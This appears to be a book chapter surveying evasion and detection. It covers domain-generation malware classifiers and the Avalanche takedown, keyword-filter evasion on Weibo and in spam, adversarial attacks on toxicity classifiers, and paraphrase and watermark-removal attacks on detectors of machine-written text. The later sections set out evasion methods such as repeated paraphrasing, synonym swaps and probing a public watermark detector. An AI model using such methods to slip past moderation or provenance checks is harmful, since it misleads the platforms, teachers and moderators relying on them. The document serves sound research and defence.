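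*Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* (2020) compared several classifiers on failed lookups from a real network, mixed with names from Plohmann's collection. Its neural network had a very low false positive rate and was at least comparable to the best existing classifiers at separating malicious names from harmless ones. The gain was clearer in identifying the malware family behind a name, where the network improved the F1 score, which penalises both missed names and wrong attributions, by more than 5 percent.

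### Names made of words

Domain names made by joining dictionary words defeat detection based on simple letter statistics. In `termacceptyear`, a name from the Matsnu family, 11 of the 13 letter pairs lie inside English words, and the two at the joins, `ma` and `ty`, are also common. A neural classifier may learn which words a family reuses, but the operators can replace the word list.

Such names also make blocklists more likely to block domains that belong to someone else. Of the 9,646 names in Plohmann's data that had owners before the malware appeared, 8,726 came from the three families that joined words. Nearly all the others were only five or six letters long. Word lists also have a drawback for operators, because many of the generated names are already taken. Most families still produced random-looking names in 2016, according to *Nothing Bot Net* (2016) by DomainTools, which supplied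 registration data for Plohmann's study.

Detectors can use the traffic to a domain instead of its spelling. Spaulding, Park and colleagues, in *Proactive Detection of Algorithmically Generated Malicious Domains*, noticed that infected machines looked up names before the operators had registered them, perhaps because some of the machines' clocks were wrong. A machine whose clock is two days fast will look up Friday's name on Wednesday. They report 99 percent accuracy on one popular type of malware, more than 48 hours before registration in some cases. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of usefulness on a real network, because if one lookup in 1,000 is malicious, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9 percent accurate.

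A domain's history provides further evidence. In *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints*, Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues (2020) had a list of registered names that malware would contact, and had to work out which belonged to innocent owners. Spelling couldn't distinguish them. Their classifier used 36 features, including the domain's registration date, whether it had a security certificate, how much traffic it received and how many of its pages were in the Internet Archive.

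Time-based features were the most useful. Criminals tended to register a name shortly before the malware started using it, whereas legitimate domains were usually older. These features are also the most expensive to evade, because criminals would have to register names long in advance and keep paying for them.

With manual checks of the hardest cases, the method matched 97.6 percent of the decisions investigators had made in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 it reduced their manual work by 76.9 percent. Of the 5,998 names to be classified that year, it labelled 4,945 as harmless. An error rate of 2.4 percent would mean about 144 wrong decisions, and each could take down a legitimate website or let criminals regain control of infected machines.

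### Gameover Zeus and Avalanche

Computed lists were most effective when authorities could also act against the rest of a botnet. Gameover Zeus, the version of Zeus that Antonakakis and colleagues call Zeus.v3, normally passed instructions from one infected machine to another. It used generated domain names only if that failed, so a takedown had to block both channels. After the 2014 operation, the authorities held 72,713 of the botnet's 74,755 registered names. The algorithm could generate 262,000 names by the end of 2015, but those whose dates had passed no longer mattered. Plohmann concluded from the registration records that this version had been "killed completely".

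Avalanche, a hosting service for criminals, supported 21 malware families. Le Pochat and colleagues report that on 30 November 2016, after a four-year investigation, authorities arrested five people, took 260 servers offline and acted against more than 800,000 domains. Registries blocked the unregistered names, which were the vast majority. Investigators seized the registered names that seemed to belong to criminals and left legitimate ones alone.

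Defenders couldn't simply block every domain that the malware contacted. Some malware made requests to `sixt.com`, a car rental company's website, and changed the result on the infected computer so that the traffic went to the criminals. A filter would have detected only an ordinary request to a well-known company.

Avalanche's malware used only predictable seeds, so defenders could compute its domain names for future years. Each of the first three rounds covered about 850,000 names, or roughly 2,300 a day, compared with 50,000 a day for Conficker's version C. The 2019 round covered almost 2 million names for the next five years and brought the total to more than 4.3 million.

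Like the Conficker Working Group, the authorities were much less successful at cleaning up the infected machines. In January 2020, machines at more than 2 million internet addresses were still trying to contact Avalanche, so the blocking had to continue, though missing a domain name was less dangerous after the arrests and the loss of the servers.

### Algorithms that stay with the operator

Some operators now generate names by algorithm and register all of them. Infoblox, a company that sells protection against malicious domains, calls this a registered DGA. Barnett, in *RDGAs the next chapter in domain generation algorithms*, explains that the operator keeps the algorithm secret instead of putting it in the malware. As with server-side polymorphism, defenders can't extract the algorithm from a sample. Because every name is registered, there is also no burst of failed lookups.

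Defenders can still look for patterns in the names and their registration records. Three domains from one sample of Hancitor, a program that installs other malware, seemed to have nothing in common, but a longer list from many samples showed that the algorithm reused sequences such as `di` and `ha`. In 2018, Infoblox built a statistical model of these names and combined it with registration data. Barnett says Infoblox could then block Hancitor's domains before the operators used them, but he doesn't give a false positive rate.

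Infoblox counted more than 2 million registered DGA domains in the six months to April 2024, or over 11,000 a day. That would be roughly 4 percent of the newly observed domains of all kinds, which DomainTools' *2024 Year in Review* counts at about 289,000 a day, if the two companies' methods were comparable. The domains Infoblox counted are not necessarily malicious, because legitimate businesses also register names in bulk, and Infoblox didn't know what most of the groups it found were for.

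The best-known example shows how easily such a pattern can mislead. In 2024, Infoblox reported that an operator it called Revolver Rabbit had spent over $1 million registering more than 500,000 domains and used them for information-stealing malware. Infoblox had found some of the domains in malware samples. After publishing the report, it learned that Revolver Rabbit was an advertising network that gave up domains when its campaigns no longer needed them. According to Barnett, neither company can confirm whether criminals later used the domains found in the samples.

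## Keyword filters, misspellings and substitute words

People trying to get a message past a word filter can use variants that a computer would reject as an address or an instruction, because human readers tolerate more errors. Someone who reads "The meeting is on Tuseday" will still arrive on the right day. An infected machine won't reach its operator's server if it gets one letter of the domain name wrong.

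When a word filter finds a forbidden word in a message, it deletes the message, masks the word or alerts a moderator. The simplest filters look for the letters of each listed word anywhere in the text. People have evaded them in three ways: by altering characters, as in `Tue5day`; by using words that sound or look alike, such as "meat" for "meet"; and by agreeing on a substitute, such as "taco night" for a Tuesday meeting.

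### Counting the spellings

Suppose that each of the seven letters in "Tuesday" has two look-alikes, such as `7` and `+` for T. With three choices per letter, there are 3^7 = 2,187 spellings. The writer may also leave each of the six gaps between letters empty or fill it with a dot, a hyphen or a space, which can be done in 4^6 = 4,096 ways. Together these give

2,187 × 4,096 = 8,957,952

spellings. A blocklist would need almost nine million entries to cover them. A filter that first deletes the separators and turns the 14 look-alikes back into letters needs only one.

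In the best-known count of this kind, Rob Cockerham claimed on his web page that there are 600,426,974,379,824,381,952 ways to spell "Viagra", a drug that spam emails often advertised. Brian Hayes explains the calculation in *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007). Cockerham listed 3 forms of V, 12 of I, 17 of each A, 2 of G and 3 of R, which makes 62,424 spellings. He then allowed any of 192 characters in each of the seven positions before, between and after the letters. Multiplying 62,424 by 192^7 gives about 6 × 10^20.

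Hayes didn't find this number credible, because inserting arbitrary characters soon makes a word unreadable. If any number of insertions counted, "vicar general" would be a spelling of "Viagra" too. He thought it safe to say there were at least a million readable spellings.

Spammers used far fewer spellings of "Viagra" than they could have. Hayes found 113 in about 10,000 spam messages, then searched for them in the 88,324 he had received over three years. The ordinary spelling was by far the most common, and `V1agra` appeared more than 400 times. Only a few spellings appeared just once, whereas a program that disguised the word differently in every message would have produced many such spellings. Most spammers therefore don't seem to have used a mutation engine, although this was one person's mail and the search would have missed any spelling that wasn't in the first sample.

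Hayes's spam filter caught nearly all these messages regardless of spelling. Like many filters by then, it learned from examples. Such a filter gives each word a score, which in the simplest case is the share of its appearances that were in spam. Hardly anyone writes `V1agra` in a legitimate email, so the word's score soon approaches 1, and the disguise makes the message easier to detect. But a spelling the filter hasn't seen has no score. Sharma and Lewis point out in *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering* that such filters lag behind spammers because they need frequent updates with new spellings.

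### Repairs, and the Scunthorpe problem

Replacing look-alike characters with ordinary letters is a form of normalisation, as emulation was for polymorphic viruses. Normalisation can create false matches. A filter that turns `5` into S and `0` into O will flag a message about room 505 if "SOS" is on its list. A filter that deletes spaces will find "noon" in "no one".

A filter can instead accept near matches. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. "Tuseday" is two edits from "Tuesday", so a filter has to allow two edits to catch it. That filter would also flag "Thursday", which is two edits away, and miss `T.u.e.s.d.a.y`, which is still easy to read but six edits away.

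Phonetic matching compares how words sound. Soundex, an old method for matching surnames, keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and gives similar consonants the same digit. It gives "Tuesday" and "Toozday" the same code, `T230`, but also gives that code to the unrelated word "toast".

False positives of this kind are known as the Scunthorpe problem. In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from creating accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. A Scottish software specialist had trouble with filters when he put his job title in his emails, because "specialist" contains "Cialis", another drug advertised in spam. Hotmail also rejected his surname, Cockburn, and at first advised him to spell it with a zero, a common way to evade such filters.

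Looser matching caused other errors. In 2004, London's Horniman Museum did not receive some of its email because filters treated its name as a disguised spelling of "horny man". In 2008, a phonetic filter on the free wireless network in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's own name.

A filter that matches only whole words lets "Scunthorpe" through, but it also misses a forbidden word with an extra letter attached. Administrators can list exceptions, as Whakatāne did, though usually only after someone has complained. Neither remedy helps when the forbidden word has a legitimate use. In 2003, a new spam filter at the British House of Commons blocked emails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which members were then debating. As recently as October 2026, the game publisher Chaosium said it would rename a fictional god, largely because automatic filters were mistaking part of the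 name for a racial slur.

Using a dictionary can reduce such errors. Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, applied the technique that Wong later used on viruses. Their hidden states were positions in the words of a 45,475-word dictionary, and the visible output was the disguised text. Given a text *o*, the program looks for the sequence of words *x* that maximises

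*P*(*x*) *P*(*o* | *x*).

The first factor measures how common the words are, and the second how likely a spammer is to disguise them as *o*. The program estimated the second by comparing the shapes and sounds of characters, so it could identify `<` as a possible C without a prior example.

Lee and Ng's program restored 796 of 849 disguised words in real spam, or 94 percent, and 59 of 60 spellings of "Viagra" from Cockerham's page. A set of handwritten rules had missed 6 of 12 examples. But the program processed only 240 characters a second, so a 2,400-character email would take ten seconds. It also changed innocent words that weren't in its dictionary, turning "panasonic" into "pan sonic". Lee and Ng never saw it turn an innocent word into a spam word, an error that would have caused a false positive.

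In another test, a program that had to detect disguised lines of text without restoring them was right only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary emails contain plenty of typing errors, web addresses and odd punctuation, which can look like disguised text.

### Random homophones on Weibo

Restoring characters doesn't help when the replacement is an ordinary word. Mandarin Chinese has many words that sound almost the same but use different characters. Protesters on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network, wrote "river crab" (*hé xiè*) in place of "harmonise" (*hé xié*), a slang term for censorship. Censors can add "river crab" to their list once they notice it, but they will then also block posts about actual crabs.

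In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (2015), Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert tested a program that replaced each banned word with a homophone chosen at random each time. The program combined characters with the same sounds as the banned word, ignoring tone, and picked from the 20 combinations with the most common characters. Many of these combinations had no meaning, but because their characters were common, they also appeared by chance in innocent posts. Censors who blocked them would block those posts too.

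The researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had previously censored and posted each again from new accounts, once unchanged and once with homophones substituted for words. They then checked for 48 hours which posts were still visible.

| Outcome | Original wording | Homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Published | 552 | 576 |
| Removed individually | 31 | 177 |
| Disappeared for other reasons, such as a blocked account | 195 | 62 |
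| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues report that posts with homophones lasted three times as long as the originals, an average of 3.94 hours compared with 1.3. This comparison covers only posts that Weibo removed individually, which include just 31 of the 226 original posts that disappeared. After 48 hours, nearly the same number of posts had survived in both groups. The homophones seem to have made publication slightly more likely and may have delayed removal, but they didn't prevent it.

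More than half of the unaltered posts also survived, although Weibo had censored them before. The researchers suggest that censors cared less about old news from accounts without followers. A test with current topics and popular accounts might therefore have produced a different result.

Three native speakers read each of the 608 altered posts, and for 605 posts at least two of them reported no difficulty. Such reports are a weak test of understanding, however, and the readers correctly guessed all the original keywords in only 30 percent of readings.

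The cost to censors is an estimate. On average, a homophone matched 5,510 of 11.7 million ordinary posts. Weibo users published about 100 million posts a day, so that comes to roughly 47,000 false matches a day for each banned word. A censor who reads 50 posts a minute would need

47,000 / (50 × 60) ≈ 15.7 hours

to check them. For the 422 banned words in the study, this would take about 830 people working eight-hour days. The figure assumes that censors look for one homophone per word, so checking all 20 would take longer. On the other hand, it also assumes that a person has to read every match. Software that used the rest of the post to rule out obvious coincidences would reduce the work considerably.

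### Classifiers that learn from examples

Platforms also began to use classifiers that score a whole message. In 2017 Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective, which learned from millions of comments that people had rated for toxicity. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) altered the insulting words in nine of Perspective's sample phrases by adding dots or spaces, or by doubling or swapping letters. Scores that had ranged from 79 to 91 percent fell to between 2 and 20 percent. Changing "stupid" to "stuipd" in "It's stupid and wrong" lowered its score from 89 to 17 percent.

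Perspective still gave the correctly spelled "It's not stupid and wrong" a score of 83 percent. It had learned to weigh words but behaved much like a keyword filter. Hosseini and colleagues found the system somewhat robust to random misspellings, but they chose their own alterations by trial and error, so the results don't show how often a random one would have worked.

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues tested seven hate speech classifiers more systematically. Some took whole words as input, so any misspelling became an unknown word. Others used short runs of characters, many of which a misspelling leaves unchanged. "Tuseday", for example, keeps three of the six letter pairs in "Tuesday". The table gives the F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) of one classifier of each type, before and after retraining on altered text.

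| Change to the text | Word-based | Retrained | Character-based | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | | 0.75 | |
| Letters swapped | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Numbers for letters | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Spaces removed | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Common words added | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

Retraining worked best against predictable changes, such as always writing the same number for the same letter. It couldn't help the word-based classifier when spaces were removed, because each comment then became one long word that wasn't in its training data. Adding common words to an insult worked because the classifiers weighed harmless words against hateful ones, even though the extra words didn't make the comment less insulting. Spammers had used the same trick, padding their messages with passages from Dickens.

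Google had improved Perspective by then, and the phrase with "stuipd" now scored 82 percent. But when Gröndahl and colleagues removed the spaces and added the word "love", all nine phrases scored 37 percent or less.

Language models have since become much better at reading misspelled text. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) took 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered one to five words in each, starting with the most revealing. They asked seven language models to judge whether the sentences contained misinformation and, separately, to restore the altered words. For GPT-4o-mini, they estimated how many altered words would make the model fail half the time.

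| Type of change | Fails to flag the sentence | Fails to restore the words |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| Misspelling that forms another word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Spelling by sound | 5.2 | more than 5 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Code word | 2.7 | 0.8 |

GPT-4o-mini flagged more than 80 percent of the sentences even when five words were misspelled. When four words were replaced with code words, it missed 80 percent. With a single code word, it could usually flag the sentence even when it couldn't recover the original word, because the rest of the sentence made the meaning clear.

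The estimates come from curves, some of which fit the data poorly, and the sample was small, with only 20 sentences on one subject. The models tested included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Newer models have since overtaken them and probably handle misspellings at least as well, but the experiment doesn't show how they would handle unfamiliar code words.

### Words that a community agrees on

"Algospeak" is language that people alter to get past automatic moderation while keeping it understandable to others, such as "unalive" for "kill". According to Fillies and colleagues, an earlier study collected 70 examples by interviewing social media creators and related them to TikTok's moderation.

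Fillies and colleagues found that disguising a message more heavily makes it harder to detect but also harder to understand. However, the readers in their experiment were language models, which had no shared history to draw on. How much a message can be disguised and still be understood depends on what the group already knows. Friends who have met for tacos every Tuesday understand "taco night" immediately, while a newcomer may not, even if they know both words.

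A community can produce variants without a mutation engine. Someone tries a new word, others work it out from context and repeat it, and people drop it when posts containing it start to disappear. Nobody has to plan this or know exactly what the filter blocks. Defenders have no engine to analyse, because no rule determines the next word. A filter can recover "Tuesday" from the letters of `Tue5day`, but not from "taco night", because that connection exists only in people's memories.

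But people need time to learn a new word, and by the time it reaches a large audience, it is common enough for moderators to notice and learn from the same posts. In terms of the earlier model, people use each variant for a long time *v*, so even a slow signature can catch many of its uses. The Weibo program could choose new homophones for every post, but readers then had to decode each one. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues cite research that found that substitutes invented by people were more entertaining than those generated by a program, but easier for software to decode.

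Even when moderators know what a substitute word or phrase means, blocking it may affect many people who use it innocently. A filter can block "unalive" without much harm because the word has few other uses, but blocking "taco night" would also block posts about dinner plans.

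## Paraphrase and the detection of machine-written text

Paraphrase rewords a text while keeping its meaning. Anyone who knows the language can understand the result, whereas a code phrase such as "taco night" works only if a group of friends has agreed on it beforehand. "The meeting is on Tuesday at noon" can become "We'll all get together at twelve, the day after Monday", and the two sentences share only "the" and "at". A filter can't recover the original wording by correcting the spelling, as it can with a misspelled keyword. If each sentence of a 20-sentence text can be worded in ten ways, the text has 10^20 versions.

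Paraphrase is a particular problem for detectors of machine-written text, which schools, online platforms and employers use to find out whether a language model wrote something. Most of these detectors examine the choice of words, which a paraphrase changes. The meaning of a text is of little help to them, since a person could have expressed the same thoughts.

### Word statistics, watermarks and stored text

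Statistical detectors rely on the fact that language models tend to choose probable words. After "She poured a cup of", a model usually continues with "tea" or "coffee", while a person might write "cold soup". DetectGPT, released in 2023, changes a few words of a text and measures how far this lowers the text's probability under a language model. The drop tends to be larger for machine text because its words were already close to the most probable ones. Other statistical detectors are classifiers that learn from examples to tell human text from machine text.

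A watermark is a pattern that the model itself puts into the text. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the preceding word and a secret key divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model prefers green words. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the key can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, a person's 200-word text will contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of

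√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.

Some watermarks make a language model favour "green" words, which are half the vocabulary, chosen according to the preceding word. In 200 words of unwatermarked text, about 100 are green by chance. A watermarked text with 150 green words is seven standard deviations above that. Paraphrasing breaks up the pairs of neighbouring words, and each new pair is green only half the time. If a third of the pairs survive, the paraphrase has about 117 green words. Keeping false positives near 1 percent also requires a threshold of about 117, so the detector would miss roughly half of these paraphrases.

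A retrieval detector stores everything the model has written and searches for a text that resembles the one being checked. It compares the texts by meaning, which a paraphrase has to preserve.

### What one paraphrase did to the detectors of 2023

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, a paraphrase model that can reword whole paragraphs and reorder their content. The researchers trained it on pairs of English translations of the same foreign novels, which express the same content in different words. They set each detector to flag 1 percent of human texts, then tested it on GPT-2 text before and after a single heavy paraphrase.

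| Detector | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 1.2% |

About 94 percent of the paraphrases were at least as close in meaning to their originals as a typical human paraphrase, by an automatic measure. But two of the four detectors had missed most of the text even before paraphrasing, and OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of low accuracy. The results for the watermark and DetectGPT are better evidence of paraphrase's effect because those detectors had worked well on the unaltered text.

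### Searching everything the model has written

Krishna and colleagues proposed retrieval as a defense. The company that runs the language model would do the following:

1. Convert each text the model produces into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and store it.
2. Convert any text that someone wants to check in the same way.
3. Find the stored vector that is most similar.
4. Flag the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

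Lowering the threshold catches heavier paraphrases, but it also flags more people who happened to write something similar.

With a database of 3,000 answers to questions, the best version of this detector caught 97.8 percent of the heavily paraphrased GPT-2 answers, while the watermark caught 55.8 percent. That version used BM25, a standard search method that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. Surprisingly, it did better than a version that compared meanings using vectors, which caught 87.7 percent. Even a heavy paraphrase apparently keeps enough names and unusual terms to reveal its source.

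With 15 million stored texts and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector still caught 97.3 percent of paraphrases of book-like text and 80.4 percent of paraphrases of Wikipedia-like text. With 1 million stored texts, it had caught 98.3 and 90 percent. A popular service may answer millions of requests a day, so 15 million texts could be a few days' output. If the Wikipedia figure kept falling by the same amount with every doubling of the database, the detector would catch about 64 percent with a database 100 times larger. It caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when it searched with only about 20 words.

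Only the model's owner can build such a database. It can't include text from models that people run on their own computers, and competitors' detectors may miss text from a company that doesn't want to keep a database. The database also creates a privacy risk, because the company has to store what the model wrote for every user. Anyone allowed to query the detector could submit a guess at a confidential letter and learn from a match that the model had written something like it.

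A match also doesn't prove who wrote the text first. If a student asks a model to polish her essay, the polished version enters the database and her original will match it. Someone who wanted her accused could do the same with her essay. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this method to get human texts flagged in all their tests. The detector has the same weakness as the worm detectors that learned from live traffic, because outsiders supply some of its data.

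Sadasivan and colleagues also found that repeated paraphrasing defeats retrieval much more often than a single round. The retrieval detector caught nearly all texts after one round, but fewer than about 60 percent after five. For one watermarked model, detection fell from 99.8 percent to 80.7 percent after one round and below 20 percent after five. Human raters judged that 70 percent of the paraphrases preserved the content well, but only 61 percent of those from the fifth round did. This loss limits how many times anyone can usefully paraphrase a text, because a version that changes the meaning can't replace the original.

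### A limit on the best possible detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any detector. This limit is statistical and depends on how much human and machine writing overlap, unlike the proofs about viruses, which rely on programs that do the opposite of what their detector predicts.

The proof uses a common measure of a detector's quality, the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The overlap is measured by the total variation distance,

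TV = ½ Σ |*m*(*s*) − *h*(*s*)|,

where *m*(*s*) and *h*(*s*) are the probabilities that the machine and a human write the text *s*, and the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if both write every text equally often and 1 if they never write the same one.

Suppose that a machine ends 60 percent of its emails with "Regards" and 40 percent with "Cheers", and that people do the reverse. If a detector sees only this word, TV is ½ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The bound is

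AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2,

which gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The best detector for this example treats "Regards" as the sign of a machine, and its AUROC is only 0.60.

The bound follows from the fact that a detector's detection rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. On a graph of detection rate against false positive rate, this rules out a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area under the curve is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the same formula. The limit on the detection rate is more useful to a school than the limit on the area. With TV = 0.2 and a false positive rate of 1 percent, no detector can catch more than 21 percent of machine-written texts. Catching 90 percent at the same false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

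Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to become harder because better models should imitate people more closely. They found that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human web text, although they acknowledge that total variation distance (TV), which measures this gap, is extremely difficult to estimate for real writing. But companies train chatbots to answer in a particular way, which can make their writing easier to recognise. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested Binoculars, a detector that compares the scores of two language models. It separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, but on text from MPT, an older model without such training, its AUROC was 0.43, worse than guessing.

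The bound also doesn't rule out detection by watermark, because a watermark deliberately makes machine text different from human text and so raises the total variation distance (TV) between them. Krishna and colleagues argue that the bound doesn't apply to retrieval, because searching stored texts works equally well however human the writing looks.

### Why more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one sample. With *n* independent samples from the same source, the total variation distance between the two possible sources is roughly

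1 − e^(−*nI*),

where *I* is a positive number unless human and machine texts are distributed identically. The distance therefore approaches 1 as *n* grows. In the email example, one sign-off identifies the writer 60 percent of the time. With 101 emails from the same writer, a detector can check whether "Regards" appears in more than half of them, and it will be right about 98 percent of the time. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so if a better model halves the distance, a detector needs about four times as many.

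In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two samples instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing reduced detection by about 15 percent, but longer texts remained easier to detect than short ones.

The mathematics doesn't contradict Sadasivan's bound, since more samples increase the total variation distance. The reply is convincing for a social media account with hundreds of posts, but it doesn't help much with one short essay. It also assumes that all the samples have the same kind of author, which is wrong for someone who uses a language model only occasionally. Finally, it describes an ideal detector with the exact probability that each text came from a person or a machine.

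Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) tested detectors on rewritten machine text in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*. A detector of writing style, similar to those that attribute texts to individual authors, still recognised machine text after several kinds of rewriting. Its average AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.70 for Binoculars, although it had the advantage of 100 examples from the models it had to recognise. Ordinary paraphrasing therefore left style mostly unchanged. The researchers then built a paraphraser that imitated the styles of particular people, and it evaded every detector they tried when there was only one text to judge.

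Averaging scores over several texts made detection possible again. On Reddit, five samples were enough to detect text from an earlier evasion method, but text from the new paraphraser stayed hard to detect even with 50. On blogs, which the new paraphraser hadn't been trained on, five samples were enough to detect its text. Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that teachers often have a student's earlier essays and that platforms keep people's posting histories.

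### Newer detectors and harder tests

Shill and Nandi ran nine openly available detectors on texts from RAID, a large public benchmark that includes DIPPER paraphrases. The table gives the share of machine texts that five of them detected at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrased once | Synonyms substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 59% | 22% |
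| Lastde | 41% | 18% | 9% |
| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 19% | 17% |

The study concludes that a single DIPPER paraphrase no longer evades most detectors. That is fair for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, but Lastde lost more than half its detections. DIPPER raised the AUROC of five of the nine detectors, apparently because it leaves its own signature, yet all nine caught fewer machine texts at the strict threshold. Both can happen because a paraphraser can make machine texts outscore human texts more often while lowering the highest scores, and detectors at that threshold flag only the highest-scoring texts.

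Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms did more damage to the better detectors. Machine text consists largely of probable words, so less likely synonyms make it look more human. The performance of the RADAR and RoBERTa classifiers fell less, but it was already poor.

Normalisation, which had helped against encrypted viruses and misspelled words, worked against some changes but not others. Shill and Nandi could reverse invisible characters, extra spaces and most look-alike letters by cleaning the text first. A table of 47 look-alikes reversed the letters without adding false alarms, whereas a standard table of 1,861 entries changed 15 percent of the unaltered documents and increased false alarms for four detectors. They also paraphrased every text before scoring it, hoping to cancel out an adversary's rewording, but this lowered the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT on unaltered text from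 0.95 to 0.81. Unlike an emulator, which recovers a virus's original body, a paraphraser replaces the original wording with its own and removes the evidence the detector needs.

Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) report in *PADBen* that detectors with over 90 percent accuracy on direct output from language models fail badly on text that a model has paraphrased several times. Over ten rounds of paraphrasing, the text moved steadily away from the human original without moving closer to ordinary machine text. They had expected it to become more human. Much of the benchmark is single sentences, which are hard to judge even without paraphrase, so the failures may be less severe on whole essays.

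Detection also depends on whose text the machine has reworded. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 91 to 94 percent of text written by a language model, but only 15 to 31 percent of human text that a model had rewritten. Whether the lower figure is a failure depends on what the detector is for, since a teacher who allows help with wording may not want such texts flagged.

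Commercial detectors have improved greatly on unaltered text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts from RAID or on text from recent language models. With a sample of 200, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, and RAID is public, so the companies may have used it in development. The two detectors agree less often on published articles. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had classified as machine-written and on 10 of another 500 that Pangram had classified as human.

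### Watermarks in use

Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (May 2024) reported that Google would automatically watermark text from its Gemini app and website. The system, SynthID, slightly changes how likely the model is to choose certain words. Google released the tool to other developers that October, when OpenAI was reportedly developing a text watermark but hadn't released one, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024).

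The technology news site The Decoder reports that the watermark can work with as few as three sentences and is more reliable in longer texts. TechRadar's *Google's new AI tool lets developers watermark and detect text* notes that Google acknowledged difficulties with short texts, translations and factual answers. A model that has to name the capital of France, for example, can't choose a different word to carry the watermark. Google expects detection to survive light paraphrasing, but thorough rewriting can "greatly reduce" the detector's confidence.

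SynthID has since spread much further in other media. By May 2026, it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a public detector for images, video and audio from Google and partners such as OpenAI and NVIDIA. The detector doesn't offer the same check for text, so a teacher can't use it on an essay.

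If a text detector were public, people could test paraphrases until one passed. When Sadasivan and colleagues tried this on the 2023 watermark, detection fell from 99.8 to 4 percent. A watermark also works only if the model's owner applies it, and people can reword watermarked text with another model that doesn't add one.

### Who gets accused

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) compares how often detectors flag honest writers and people who try to evade them. The researchers had a language model polish each of 642 published abstracts and write a new abstract from each article. They ran everything through a humanizer, a paraphrasing program sold for evading detectors. The table covers articles from 2023 to 2025, except in the first row.

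| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Abstracts polished by the model | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstracts written by the model | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| Polished and new abstracts after the humanizer | 3.4% | 3.9% |

An author who had a model polish her own abstract was far more likely to be flagged than one who had a model write the whole abstract and then ran it through a humanizer. The flags on recent originals aren't necessarily errors, since some of those authors may have used a language model. Pangram flagged 2.1 percent of the recent originals in chemistry and 26.6 percent of those in theology.

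Karr and colleagues call the polishing a stand-in for permitted help, but they told the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar. They also didn't check whether the humanizer preserved the scientific meaning, so some of the texts that escaped detection may have been useless as abstracts.

Other tests show high false positive rates for particular writers and kinds of text. Shill and Nandi cite a 2023 study in which detectors flagged more than 60 percent of English test essays by non-native speakers. In their own tests, RADAR flagged 61 percent of 50-word human-written texts. Invisible characters also led one detector to flag 98 percent of the human-written documents containing them.

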